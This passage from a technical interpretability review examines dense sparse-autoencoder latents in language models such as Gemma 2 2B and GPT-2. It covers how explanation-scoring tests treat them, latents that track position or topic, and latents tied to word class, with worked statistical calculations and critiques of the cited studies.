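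Smith and colleagues gave their explainer random text on which the latent doesn't fire, as well as examples from its whole activation range, and scores still fell as frequency rose. Together these changes didn't remove the trend, but without a comparison we can't tell whether they reduced it. Random text also provides only a weak contrast. Showing the explainer what distinguishes "is needed" from "is better" would require near misses, which are passages that contain the same word but on which the latent doesn't fire.

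An explainer could also propose a rule, test it by writing or selecting text that should activate the latent, and revise the rule based on the result. Paulo and colleagues mention earlier systems that explain neurons in vision models through similar repeated experiments. The method suits dense latents because they provide many firings to test against, but it would work only if the explainer had enough context.

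Sun and colleagues also tried explaining some dense latents one passage at a time, which helps when a latent seems to stand for different things in different texts.

### One label for half of an axis

Most dense latents belong to an antipodal pair, but the standard pipelines explain and score each latent separately.

Window-level tests can hardly distinguish the two halves. Suppose each half has a density of 30%. They never fire on the same token, but each fires in more than 99.99% of 32-token windows, so they are active in almost exactly the same windows. Swapping their explanations, so that each described the opposite of the truth, would barely change the SAEBench result. Detection would at best depend on the few windows where only one of them is silent.

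Scoring single tokens would help, but cutting an axis in two also creates many borderline cases. Let the coordinate along the axis be normally distributed, and let one latent fire on the upper half of its range. Suppose that an explanation allows the scorer to estimate the coordinate, with a correlation of $r$ between the estimate and the true value. If the estimates are normally distributed too, the scorer correctly predicts whether the latent fires with probability

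$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

For $r=0.8$ this is 0.80. A correlation of 0.8 would be an excellent simulation score, but the scorer is still wrong about one token in five because so many tokens lie close to the threshold. At a density of 30%, about 27% of all firings are within a quarter of a standard deviation of the threshold. Detection and fuzzing sample evenly from the latent's range of activation strengths, so these weak firings count as much as the strong ones. A sparse latent that responds to one specific word has far fewer borderline tokens.

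Explaining the two latents together would fix this. The explainer would read examples from both ends of the axis and describe the difference between them. The scorer would then predict $f_1-f_2$, the signed difference between the two latents' values. In the example, the correlation with this difference would stay close to 0.8, since the borderline tokens have small values and errors on them have little effect. Sun and colleagues take a similar approach when they compare the combined activation of one pair with the model's uncertainty.

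An SAE with signed latents would avoid the problem in the first place. Neither repair guarantees that the axis has a simple meaning. Nor does either guarantee that the next SAE will learn the same axis, given the results on random seeds in *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*.

### How a broad rule fares in each test

A dense latent does not have to score badly, because a rule that covers many tokens can still be short and easy to apply. For example, "fires on nouns" covers a large share of English text, and a language model can apply it with few mistakes.

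Sun and colleagues found a rule of about this breadth for many dense latents in the early layers of Gemma 2 2B. They sorted the tokens of some 10,000 sentences by part of speech. Whether a token was a noun, proper noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicted the firing of these latents fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.8. For a yes-or-no prediction, this area equals balanced accuracy, so the rule is right about 80% of the time when the latent fires on half the tokens tested. That compares well with the typical detection and fuzzing scores of about 0.75 for sparse latents, although the tests are different.

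To see how the standard tests would score such a rule, consider a latent that fires on 30% of tokens and an explanation that is equally accurate on firing and silent tokens. Assume that errors are independent and that the scorer applies the explanation exactly as written. For simulation scoring, treat the latent as either on or off.

| Test | Rule right on 80% of tokens | Right on 95% | Right on 99% |
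|---|---|---|---|
| One marked token per window | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Simulation | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Fuzzing with ten marked tokens | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Detection, even split | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| SAEBench | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The objection is correct for an almost exact rule. At 99% accuracy, the latent scores well on every test despite its density. At 80%, the same explanation would look useless in detection, poor in fuzzing, quite good in simulation and perfect in SAEBench. The detection score is the lowest because nearly every window where the latent doesn't fire contains at least one token that the rule wrongly matches. If the latent fired in longer runs, the errors would probably cluster too, and the scores would differ less between tests.

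Some published explanations suggest that an explanation's precision affects its score more than its breadth does. Paulo and colleagues list eight latents that fire on chosen words of a sample sentence, a selection that favours latents that fire often. One explanation covers first-, second- and third-person pronouns, both singular and plural, a broad class but easy to recognise. It scored 0.90 on detection and 0.70 on fuzzing. Another covers proper and common nouns for "people, places, ideas, or concepts" and scored 0.68 and 0.56 on the same tests. Paulo and colleagues don't give the densities, and two latents can't establish a pattern, but the first explanation makes it clear to a scorer what to exclude, while the second excludes very little.

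Testing single tokens in long passages would show which dense latents have a good approximate rule and which have none. A rule that is right on 80% of tokens would score 0.80 instead of 0.50. If the best available rule for a latent is right on only 55% of tokens, it would score 0.55, and changing the windows or negatives would not raise that score. Researchers would then need a better explanation or a different kind of evidence that the latent means anything.

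## Dense latents that track position in the text

Position is a convenient test case for dense latents because researchers don't have to guess at an explanation first. They can count the tokens before each token and check whether a latent's activation tracks that count.

### Three recurring latents in GPT-2 small

Gao and colleagues manually examined the densest latents of several SAEs they had trained in different ways on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The same two latents were the densest in every SAE. One fires on about 40% of tokens and becomes more active towards the end of the context, the text that the model reads at once. The other fires on about 35% and is most active near the start, though not on the first token. Every context was only 64 tokens long, so the end was only a few sentences after the start.

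Both latents looked as if they should fire more often than they did, and Gao and colleagues think the TopK rule probably cuts off the latents' lower values. If so, whether the first latent fires on the 35th token depends partly on how many stronger latents are active there, which you can't predict from position alone.

The third densest latent fires on about 30% of tokens and responds most strongly to the first token, usually with a value between 14.6 and 14.8. Only one token in 64 is a first token, so about 95% of this latent's firings are on other tokens. These are much weaker and looked uninterpretable. Gao and colleagues suspect interference, in which unrelated content has a small component along the first-token direction. The latent also has an opposite partner, which they suspect serves to cancel these spurious firings.

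A threshold of 10 would make this latent sparse, firing on 1.6% of tokens, and "the first token" would explain it perfectly. Without that threshold, the same explanation misses 19 out of 20 firings, even though the direction means the same thing.

### The correlation test in Gemma 2

Sun and colleagues replaced manual inspection with a systematic test. They ran Gemma 2 2B on 5,000 contexts of 1,024 tokens and projected each residual-stream activation onto the decoder direction of every dense latent. They then computed Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, between the projection and three distances: from the last full stop, from the last newline and from the start of the context. These distances stand in for position in the sentence, the paragraph and the whole text. A correlation of 1 means the projection always rises with distance, and −1 means it always falls. They counted a latent as a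 position latent if $|\rho|$ exceeded 0.4 for at least one distance.

Latents that track sentences and paragraphs are common before layer 10, while latents that track position in the context occur throughout the model. In each category, a group of latents is clearly separate from the rest. Sun and colleagues find it unsurprising that these signals are dense, since position is always of some use to a model. For example, the distance from the start of a sentence helps predict a full stop.

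They also checked whether the paragraph latents only respond to newline characters. In their layer 5 example, they inserted extra newlines into a passage as formatting, and the latent's projection still followed the real paragraphs. This is good evidence against a plain newline detector, at least for that latent. Distance from the last newline is therefore an imperfect measure of position in the paragraph, so the correlation may understate how well the latent tracks that position. Deleting the newlines between real paragraphs would show whether the model can find paragraph breaks from content alone.

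### How much a correlation of 0.4 shows

With about five million tokens, even a tiny correlation would be statistically significant, so the cut-off of 0.4 serves to set a minimum strength. That minimum is not demanding, because a rank correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variation in ranks.

The previous section's model of a latent that fires on the upper half of an axis shows what this means for firing. If position and projection are jointly normal once each is put on a suitable scale, someone who knows the exact position of every token, and nothing else, could predict the firing with the following accuracy:

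| Rank correlation with position | Variation in ranks explained | Firing predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 16% | 64% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 71% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 86% |

A latent that only just passes the test would therefore have a poor explanation even if a scorer had the whole text and applied the rule without error. (Cropping the text to short windows would make matters worse, as explained in the previous section.)

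The same correlation can also arise in another way. Suppose the projection falls steadily over the first share $p$ of the context and then fluctuates at random at a lower level. The rank correlation with position is then

$$|\rho| = 1-(1-p)^3$$

which reaches 0.4 at $p=0.16$, or about 160 tokens out of 1,024. So a latent near the cut-off might follow position loosely all the way through, or follow it perfectly for 160 tokens and not at all after that. A plot of the average projection at each position would tell these cases apart.

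The test can also miss position latents. If a direction's projection peaks in the middle of the context and is equally low at both ends, its rank correlation with position is zero, however regular the pattern is.

The test uses the projection onto the decoder direction, so it doesn't measure how well position predicts when the latent fires. Firing depends on the encoder direction and the threshold, neither of which affects the projection. The projection also includes anything else the model writes along the decoder direction, such as part of a position signal on a neighbouring axis. The two latents in an antipodal pair have projections that differ mainly in sign, so they tend to pass or fail together, and the number of position latents can be up to twice the number of position axes.

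Measured density also depends on text length. Sun and colleagues took their densities from Neuronpedia, a public website with a page for each latent. For the layer-5 SAE that supplied their examples, the densities on those pages come from 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens each. A latent that fires on only the first 100 tokens of a text would have a density of 78% in such prompts, but 10% in contexts of 1,024 tokens. A latent that starts firing only after the 200th token would never fire in the 128-token prompts, so it would not count as dense and the position test would leave it out.

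### Separating sentences from paragraphs

Latents that correlate with distance from the last full stop also tend to correlate with distance from the last newline. The two distances are correlated because a paragraph usually begins where a sentence does. If they correlate at 0.5 and the relationships are roughly linear, a latent that tracks only distance from the last full stop, with a correlation of 0.8, would correlate at about 0.4 with distance from the last newline.

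Sun and colleagues acknowledge the overlap. In their overview of the layers, they labelled latents that passed both tests as sentence-tracking, so the split between the two kinds depends partly on that rule. A partial correlation, which measures the relation to one distance while holding the other fixed, would separate the two better. But if some latents mix both distances, as they suspect, even this might not yield two distinct groups.

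### Units whose firing depends on position

Stronger evidence about firing comes from the language models' own neurons. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied OPT, a family of models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Its neurons are either exactly zero or active, so there is no doubt about when one fires. For each neuron they computed the mutual information between firing and position,

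$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[q_t\log\frac{q_t}{q}+(1-q_t)\log\frac{1-q_t}{1-q}\right]$$

where $q_t$ is the share of texts in which the neuron fires at position $t$, $q$ is its overall firing frequency and $T$ is 2,048. This measure is zero if position tells nothing about firing, and it detects patterns of any shape, including ones that rise and fall.

The cut-off of 0.05 is again lenient. With natural logarithms, a neuron would pass if it fired on 66% of tokens in the first half of the text and 34% in the second. But many neurons far exceeded the cut-off. Some fired at every position within certain ranges and at none outside them, whether the text was from Wikipedia, mathematics problems or computer code. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such neurons together covered all positions, and none was redundant. Position almost completely explains when these neurons fire.

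Voita and colleagues found that position-tracking neurons had less precise patterns in larger models. Neurons that switch on and off repeatedly through the text were the most common kind in models below 6.7 billion parameters, but the larger models had none. The position-tracking neurons in the larger models were mostly tied to broad ranges, such as the beginning of the text.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) used the same measure on GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds. They first looked for neurons whose activations on 100 million tokens closely matched those of neurons in the other models, and only 1 to 5% qualified. Some of these were position neurons, mostly in layers 0 to 2. Their recurrence suggests that training reliably produces neurons for position. SAE latents for position may not recur in the same way, because a model's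 neurons are fixed units, while SAE training has to select directions within a dense subspace.

The clearest case of SAE latents that track position comes from *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs* (Chughtai and Lau, 2024), which studies the activations entering the first layer of GPT-2 small. Each activation there is the sum of the token's vector and a learned vector for its position, so the position signal is known exactly and the latents can be checked against it. Chughtai and Lau averaged each latent's value over all possible tokens at each position and used the highest average as its position score. About 50 of the 24,576 latents scored highly, and their values hardly changed with the token. Latents for position and latents for particular tokens were almost entirely separate, but Chughtai and Lau don't expect this to hold in later layers, where attention mixes the two kinds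 of information.

Each of these latents covers one range of neighbouring positions, except that the first few positions have latents of their own. Many are probably not dense, because a latent that covers 10 of the 128 positions in the SAE's training contexts has a density of only about 8%. The explanation "fires on tokens 60 to 69" could be nearly exact, but a scorer would need to be given the position of its text window in the original context.

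Even these explanations hold only up to the 128th token, the last position the SAE saw in training. Beyond that, the position latents fired as if the text were at a much earlier position. Chughtai and Lau note that SAEs for Pythia, a family of models with a different position encoding, don't seem to break down in this way. The study took a few days and examined an unusually simple layer.

### Position in models with relative encodings

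GPT-2 and OPT receive absolute position as part of their input. Many later models, including Gemma 2, instead use rotary encodings, which rotate the vectors that attention compares so that each raw attention score depends on the distance between two tokens and not on their absolute positions. Nothing in the design writes position into the residual stream. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) concludes that relative encodings of this kind use up positional information during attention and leave none in the hidden states. If that were strictly true, Gemma 2 should have no latents that track position in the context.

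Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, found that attention scores depend partly on absolute position in rotary models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families. For each attention head, they fitted the raw scores with a separate value for every distance between tokens, then measured how much the fit improved when they added the absolute positions. The largest improvement in $R^2$ for any head was 0.05 in Llama, 0.11 in Qwen and 0.24 in Mistral.

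Position information leaks in partly because a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Its attention weights must sum to one, so they depend on how many tokens share them. If a head gives every token the same raw score, the first token receives a weight of 1/2 from the second token, 1/25 from the 25th and 1/256 from the 256th. A head that copies a fixed vector from the first token would then write less of it as the text goes on, and the amount would indicate position. This is consistent with an earlier result from Voita and colleagues, who trained a small model without position encoding and found that it still developed strong position neurons.

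The leak that Ruscio and colleagues measured falls about fourfold after the first five tokens, roughly halves again after the twelfth, and is small beyond the 25th. By the formula above, a direction that followed position only for the first 25 tokens of 1,024 would have a rank correlation of about 0.07. The context-tracking latents in Gemma 2 must therefore reflect a much longer trend. The two results are compatible because Ruscio and colleagues measured the effect of position on attention scores, and the residual stream may carry a position signal that has little effect on those scores.

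In many models, later tokens attend heavily to a special token that marks the start of the sequence. When Ruscio and colleagues moved this token to position 8 in Llama and Mistral, the attention moved with it. A latent that seems to track the first position in such a model may therefore be responding to the special token, which could be tested by moving the token.

### A count that follows a curve

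The most detailed account of a position signal in a large commercial model is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. To do this, the model has to track the number of characters since the last newline.

A linear probe, which reads a quantity off a single direction, recovered this count from the residual stream with an $R^2$ of 0.985. But when Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve rather than a line, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. A single direction can therefore easily pass a correlation test even when the model represents the quantity along a curve. The position latents in Gemma 2 could also reflect a curved representation, though nobody has shown that they do.

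The evidence here is also causal. Deleting the subspace that contains the curve hurt the model's predictions substantially only where the next token was a newline. Replacing the part of the activation that encodes the current count with the average for a different count changed where the model broke the line. Sun and colleagues did not intervene on their position latents in this way, so whether Gemma 2 uses those directions remains untested.

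Ten units from a sparse dictionary similar to an SAE together cover the curve. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters into a line and another from about 45 to 65. Usually two are active at once, so their average density is about 20% on text of this kind, well above the usual cut-off for a dense latent. Each has a short and fairly accurate explanation, but an explainer would have to count the characters in its examples to find it.

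## Dense latents that follow the topic of the passage

In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found dense latents whose meaning seems to change from text to text, unlike that of a position latent. Such a latent tends to fire on stretches about one topic, but the topic depends on the text. Sun and colleagues call these context-binding latents and suggest that their directions work like registers, storage places whose contents vary with the text.

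The main example is an antipodal pair of latents at layer 12, 7541 and 2009. In a news story about a casino, 7541 fires on facts about the casino and 2009 on the search for a buyer. In a story about Lebanon, 7541 fires on healthcare and 2009 on a press conference. In pairs like this, the active latent often switches when the main topic or entity changes.

The stretches are less continuous than this description suggests. If a latent with density $p$ fired independently on each token, its runs would last $1/(1-p)$ tokens on average, or 1.4 tokens at a density of 30%. Sun and colleagues divided each latent's actual average run length by this expected length. The ratios they plot go up to about 4, excluding a few outliers. At 30% density, even a ratio of 4 means an average run of under six tokens, so the long blocks must have gaps in them or occur alongside many short firings.

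### Steering towards one topic or the other

Sun and colleagues tested whether these directions affect what the model writes. They took texts from RedPajama, an open training dataset, and cut each one after a newline at least 400 tokens in. For each latent in a pair, they collected the phrases of five or more consecutive tokens on which it had fired. Gemma 2 2B then continued the text three times, once without steering, once steered towards the first latent and once towards the second.

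To steer generation, Sun and colleagues removed the component of the last token's activation along the pair's directions, then added the chosen latent's direction at twice its strength from earlier in the text. In the casino story, steering towards 7541 produced a passage about who owns the casino and which competitor is still open, while steering towards 2009 produced one about the company's search for a buyer. In the Lebanon story, the two continuations were about aid to Syrian refugees and about what the US ambassador had said.

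A judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, compared each continuation with the two sets of phrases. It decided whether the continuation was closer to the first latent's phrases, closer to the second's, or unclear. A flip is a steered continuation whose verdict differs from the verdict on the unsteered one, and the score for a pair is

$$\text{share of correct flips} = \frac{\text{flips towards the latent used for steering}}{\text{all flips}}$$

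If the unsteered casino continuation resembles 7541's phrases, steering towards 2009 can produce a correct flip, but steering towards 7541 can only leave the verdict unchanged or change it wrongly. If steering only disturbed the text at random, both steering directions would change the verdict equally often, and about half the flips would be correct (ignoring changes to "unclear").

Sun and colleagues plotted this share for pairs with at least 40 flips and at least one latent above 20% density. In their overview of the layers, they counted a pair as context-binding if the share exceeded 75%. One pair at layer 12 reached 76.5% and one at layer 13 reached 81.5%. They give no value for latents 7541 and 2009, but list the pair among the 11 with the highest scores, all in layers 12 to 17.

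The share doesn't depend on how often steering changed the verdict. A score of 80% could come from 40 flips in 80 steered continuations, which would be a large effect, or from 40 in 800, which would be a small one.

For the 11 pairs, the judge also compared the continuations with phrases on which the same latents had fired in other texts. Between 53% and 80% of these verdicts were "unclear", compared with between 2.4% and 5.1% when the phrases came from the same text. For the pair 7541 and 2009, the rates were 71% with phrases from other texts and 4.3% with phrases from the same text, close to the averages for all 11 pairs.

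### Explanations from one text and from several

Sun and colleagues also had Gemini explain latent 7541 from five examples at a time. When all five came from one text, the explanations were usually specific, such as the *Beautiful Creatures* book series, the band Greta Van Fleet, or the effect of trauma on children's mental health. When the five came from different texts, the explanations were vague, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts".

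Standard pipelines almost always give the explainer windows from different texts. Paulo and colleagues drew the explainer's 40 windows from about 39,000 separate stretches of text. If a latent fires about equally often in all the stretches, the probability that at least two of the 40 windows come from the same stretch is about 2%. The scorer then has to apply the explanation to windows from still other texts.

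If 7541 stands for a different topic in each text, no fixed explanation can do well in this procedure. An explanation that mentions casinos would be wrong for almost every text, and one broad enough to cover every text would usually cover 2009's topics too. Both would score near chance in a balanced test, even if someone who knew each text's topic could predict most of the firings.

### Other explanations for the same results

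The continuations that Sun and colleagues published also fit a fixed but abstract meaning, such as background as opposed to current events. Both continuations for latent 7541 give background facts, one about the casino's owners and the other about the amount of aid. Both continuations for latent 2009 report what people are currently doing or saying. Such a meaning would be hard to recognise in five scattered phrases. However, with only two texts, it is easy to think of some contrast like this.

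The many "unclear" verdicts don't rule this out. A judge given phrases about casinos and buyers, then a passage about refugees in Lebanon, will probably find that neither set of phrases matches, whether or not the passage has the right abstract property. The other verdicts, 29% of the total for this pair, would be more informative. If the property is constant, they should still favour the latent used for steering, whereas pure context-binding predicts an even split. Sun and colleagues report only the unclear share, and they accept that an abstract, uninterpretable property is hard to rule out.

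The vague explanations are ambiguous too. Four of the ten listed for different texts refer to specific entities or concepts, in nearly the same words. They could reflect a property that stays the same across texts, or they could be what Gemini writes when five phrases have nothing in common. Asking Gemini to explain five random phrases from different texts would help to tell which.

A latent may also combine several constant properties. Individual dense latents change with the random seed, so 7541 may not lie along a natural axis. Suppose that its direction is an equal mixture of three independent properties, such as speech versus narration, people versus places, and past versus present. In a text where only one of these varies, that property determines when the latent fires, so the latent can seem to change meaning from one text to another. Across all texts, its projection has a correlation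 of $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58, with each property. By the formula given earlier for half of an axis, an explanation based on one property would be right on about 70% of tokens.

Specific explanations based on a single text are weak evidence because they may overfit to that text. Given five examples of the buffer latent from one article about Korea, an explainer would probably describe it as being about the Korean border, although the latent fires on buffers everywhere. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this problem and rely on the steering experiment to support their interpretation. Testing each explanation on a part of the text the explainer had not seen would address overfitting directly.

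Steering has a similar weakness, because both topics are already in the prompt. Any change to the activations that sends the model back to one of the earlier stretches can produce a correct flip. A register might work this way, since attention heads in later layers could match the altered activation to earlier tokens with the same component and copy information from them. But other directions that differ between the two stretches might do the same, so the comparison with unsteered text can't show whether the effect is specific to the latents' direction. Steering along the difference between the average activations of the two stretches, or along a sparse latent active in only one of them, would be a better comparison.

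Selection is less of a threat to the main result. If each flip independently had a 0.5 probability of being correct, a pair with 40 flips would exceed 75% about once in 3,000 attempts, so chance is unlikely to explain the two pairs with published figures. Chance may still have inflated those figures, since the standard error with 40 flips is about 7 percentage points and these pairs are among the best of many. The top 11 pairs also do not show how common context-binding is among dense latents.

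Selected examples are also easy to over-interpret. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* describes a signed latent in Pythia-1B that fires positively on a sentence about an education campaign and negatively on text about Murdoch-owned media and on product advertising. The paper warns that its examples are selected and not blinded, and are not evidence that two-sided latents generally represent opposite concepts.

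### What research on binding adds

Sun and colleagues connect their latents to earlier work on binding, the way a model keeps track of which attributes belong to which entity, but they don't claim to have found a binding mechanism. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarizes several studies that found that models bind by order, using representations that don't depend on content. For example, if box A contains an apple and box B a banana, the model can mark both box B and the banana as "second", then use this mark to answer a question about box B.

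A latent that fires on the second topic a text introduces would look like a context-binding latent, because it would fire on a banana in one text and a buyer in another, yet the same short explanation would fit both. Researchers could check whether latent 7541 prefers whichever topic a text introduces first. Short windows taken from the middle of texts would not reveal such a rule.

Binding research also uses a stricter version of the steering experiment. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), each prompt lists two entities with an attribute each, then asks about one of them. The intervention subtracts the average activation for the first place in the list and adds the average for the second, or the reverse. A flip counts only if the model outputs the other entity's attribute, so no judge has to decide what a passage resembles. The averages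 come from half of the entities and the test uses the other half, so the intervention can't rely on particular names. A comparable test for latents 7541 and 2009 would put one fact in each latent's stretch of text and check whether reversing the axis changes the model's answer to a question.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, traced the updating of bindings to a small group of attention heads in Gemma and Llama models. In the Gemma models, the binding information appears clearly in the heads' queries and keys, the vectors whose match determines which tokens a head reads from. If latents 7541 and 2009 take part in binding, their axis should affect the queries or keys of heads in later layers. Sun and colleagues suggest investigating circuits that involve dense subspaces, and testing for this effect would be one place to start.

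*Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) provides the closest comparison for a signal that lasts through a passage. Bogdan and Lindsey gave Qwen3-32B 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters, with four sentences per character that implied one of 15 traits. Probes on the full stops could recover the current character's trait almost perfectly, and could also recover the previous character's trait. The model stores the two traits in different directions, which Bogdan and Lindsey call the current-entity and prior-entity slots (their probe weights had a correlation of only 0.11).

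What each slot refers to depends on the position in the text, but the directions for its contents are fixed. "The current character is patient" has the same direction whether the character is George or Mark. An SAE latent for that direction could stay active through a whole description and keep the same explanation. Long activity alone is therefore not evidence that a latent's meaning changes.

Bogdan and Lindsey also found that the model used the prior-entity slot to work out which character followed another, but not to answer direct questions such as whether anyone in the story is tall, although the slot contained the answer. A model may therefore use the information in an activation for only some tasks. Sun and colleagues' experiment shows more than probing would, because steering changed the output. However, they steered at twice the latents' earlier strength, which may exaggerate the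 direction's normal role.

### SAEs that take the order of tokens into account

An ordinary SAE treats each token separately, so it has to represent a continuing topic again on every token. *Priors in Time* (2025) argues that this conflicts with how language models work, because SAEs are built on the assumption that the number of latents needed stays constant through a text, while the model may accumulate concepts as the text goes on. The paper's method splits each activation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a sparse part that is new. Topic signals that last through a passage would mostly belong to the predictable part, which doesn't have to be sparse.

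Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how long such signals last in Pythia-160M and in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the layer that contains 7541 and 2009. Let $z_j^{(t)}$ be the projection of token $t$'s activation onto latent $j$'s decoder direction. The persistence after $\tau$ more tokens is

$$R_j(\tau)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[z_j^{(t+\tau)}\mid f_j^{(t)}>0\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[z_j\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[z_j^{(t)}\mid f_j^{(t)}>0\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[z_j\big]}$$

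Persistence is 1 if the projection stays as high as it was when the latent fired, and 0 if it has returned to its average. It fell more slowly in natural documents than in sequences made of sentences from different documents, so part of the signal must depend on the document as a whole. The same comparison for latent 7541 would show how much of its activity depends on a continuing topic and how much on individual sentences.

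Luo and colleagues then built an SAE in which each latent has a memory. If $a_j^{(t)}$ is the latent's sparse activation on token $t$, the decoder uses the state

$$h_j^{(t)}=\lambda_j h_j^{(t-1)}+(1-\lambda_j)\,a_j^{(t)}$$

where training learns the persistence $\lambda_j$ separately for each latent. At $\lambda_j=0.99$, the effect of one firing takes 69 tokens to fall by half. A topic can then remain in the reconstruction for a long time after a single firing, so the latent doesn't have to be dense. Most latents learned short memories.

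A linear probe on the 1% of latents with the longest memories could predict the current subject nearly as well as one on latents chosen using subject labels. The probe uses the same weights for every text, so its success means that the model represents at least some topic information the same way in every text. The model could also use registers. Training an SAE that can carry topics forward, then looking for a direction close to the axis of latents 7541 and 2009, would show whether the pair still appears in such an SAE.

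Other methods change which signals an SAE favours. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds a training term that encourages some latents to have similar values on neighbouring tokens. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) objects that these SAEs still learn to reconstruct individual tokens, an objective it associates with surface features. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) trains SAEs on the average activation over a whole span, which yields latents that describe the span. However, averaging could hide a pair like 7541 and 2009, because the positive and negative values along their axis partly cancel out if a passage alternates between casino facts and the search for a buyer.

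### Scoring explanations that depend on the text

A pipeline that allowed a different explanation for each text would have to test each explanation on the text it was written for. The explainer could read the first half of a long document, with the firings of both latents marked, and describe how the stretches where latent 7541 fires differ from those where latent 2009 fires. The scorer would then predict from this explanation which latent fires on selected tokens in the second half.

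The scorer must not be shown whether the latent is active on neighbouring tokens, because it could then score well without using the topic. If a latent is active on 30% of tokens, in runs that average five tokens, guessing that its state is the same as on the previous token is right 88% of the time. The test tokens should also come well after the last example given to the explainer, and the explanation should score higher than one written for a different document.

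Comparing this score with that of one short explanation for all texts would help to separate the accounts given above:

| What latent 7541 tracks | Explanation from the same text | One explanation for all texts |
|---|---|---|
| A constant abstract property | Good | Good, if the explainer finds the property |
| A mixture of three constant properties | Good where one property dominates | About 70% right if it names one property |
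| A different topic in each text | Good | Near chance |
| Nothing recognisable | Near chance | Near chance |

The same-text column needs its own baseline, because a flexible explainer may find a topic that fits almost any direction in one document. Running the procedure on random directions, with thresholds set to match latent 7541's density, would show how much of the accuracy comes from that flexibility.

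An explanation written after seeing where latent 7541 fires in half of a document can't predict its firings in a new document, even if it scores well on the same text. To predict those, researchers would need a rule for which topic each of the two latents follows in a given text, perhaps based on the order in which the topics appear. They would then give the scorer the rule and the full text, but no examples of the latent firing in that text.

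## Dense latents tied to word class or to the model's output, and the unexplained rest

Position and topic explain only some of the dense latents in Gemma 2 2B. In the first few layers, many others activate depending on the grammatical class of the current token. In the last layer, many affect which token the model predicts next, and this effect is hard to infer from the text that activates them.

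### Content words in the early layers

The word-class rule described earlier comes from tests that Sun and colleagues ran on the Brown Corpus, a collection of edited American English in which every word has a part-of-speech tag. They merged the detailed tags into broader classes and checked how well each class predicted the firing of each dense latent over about 200,000 tokens. Most single classes, such as verbs, predicted firing poorly, as did articles, prepositions and other function words. Nouns and proper nouns together predicted it quite well. The rule that reached an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of about 0.8 for many latents uses a broader class, "meaningful words", which adds verbs, adjectives and adverbs to nouns and proper nouns.

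A short calculation shows why the AUC of a yes-or-no rule equals its balanced accuracy. Pick one token at random where the latent fires and one where it is silent. Let $t$ be the share of firing tokens that are meaningful words, and $u$ the share of silent tokens that are not. The AUC counts the pair as 1 if only the firing token is a meaningful word, and as ½ if both tokens are or neither is:

$$\text{AUC} = tu + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[t(1-u)+(1-t)u\big] = \frac{t+u}{2}$$

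The right-hand side is the balanced accuracy. Comparing the rule's 0.8 with the typical detection or fuzzing score of about 0.75 favours the rule for three reasons. The corpus supplies the correct tags, so no scorer can misapply the rule. Each answer concerns one token instead of a whole window. Finally, the 0.8 describes the latents that the rule fits best, while the 0.75 is a median over latents of all kinds.

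The same AUC can describe quite different latents. If half of all tokens are meaningful words, an AUC of 0.8 implies the following:

| Density of the latent | Firings that are on meaningful words | Meaningful words on which it fires |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98% | 39% |
| 30% | 92% | 55% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% |

At 20% density, the latent fires almost exclusively on meaningful words, but on only four in ten of them, and the rule doesn't predict which. Many of the word-class latents are probably like this, because their densities tend to be low. Sun and colleagues note that the latents just above 5% and 10% density in layers 0 to 4 are largely part-of-speech latents. "Fires on meaningful words" is true of such a latent, but a better explanation would have to identify which meaningful words it fires on.

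The examples also suggest that the class isn't quite right. In an opposite pair at layer 2, latent 15089 fires on words that carry a lot of meaning, while 13092 fires on function words such as "the" and "in" but also on proper nouns. Latent 7507 at layer 3 fires selectively on proper nouns. Perhaps the layer 2 axis separates words with a dictionary meaning from names and function words. Moving proper nouns to the other side of the rule could test this on the same tagged corpus.

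A latent for content words also turned up in a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. A transcoder predicts the outputs of the model's MLP layers (the parts of a transformer that process each token separately) instead of rebuilding its own input. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Brian Chen and Joshua Batson inspected the ten densest latents of a transcoder with 30 million latents, trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found plausible interpretations for six. The densest responds to content words, and others respond to newlines, commas, or places where a sentence might end.

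Chen and Batson had thought that such a large dictionary might split dense latents into sparser ones. Because these ten were not split, they suspect that all ten have some interpretable role. Their interpretations are best guesses from looking at examples, and they present the note as preliminary work.

Unlike dense SAE latents, these do not form antipodal pairs. The two with the most clearly complementary meanings, "unlikely to end a sentence" and "possible end of a sentence or clause", have a cosine similarity of only −0.14. The content-word latent therefore doesn't depend on SAEs splitting an axis in two.

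### Latents that change the model's confidence

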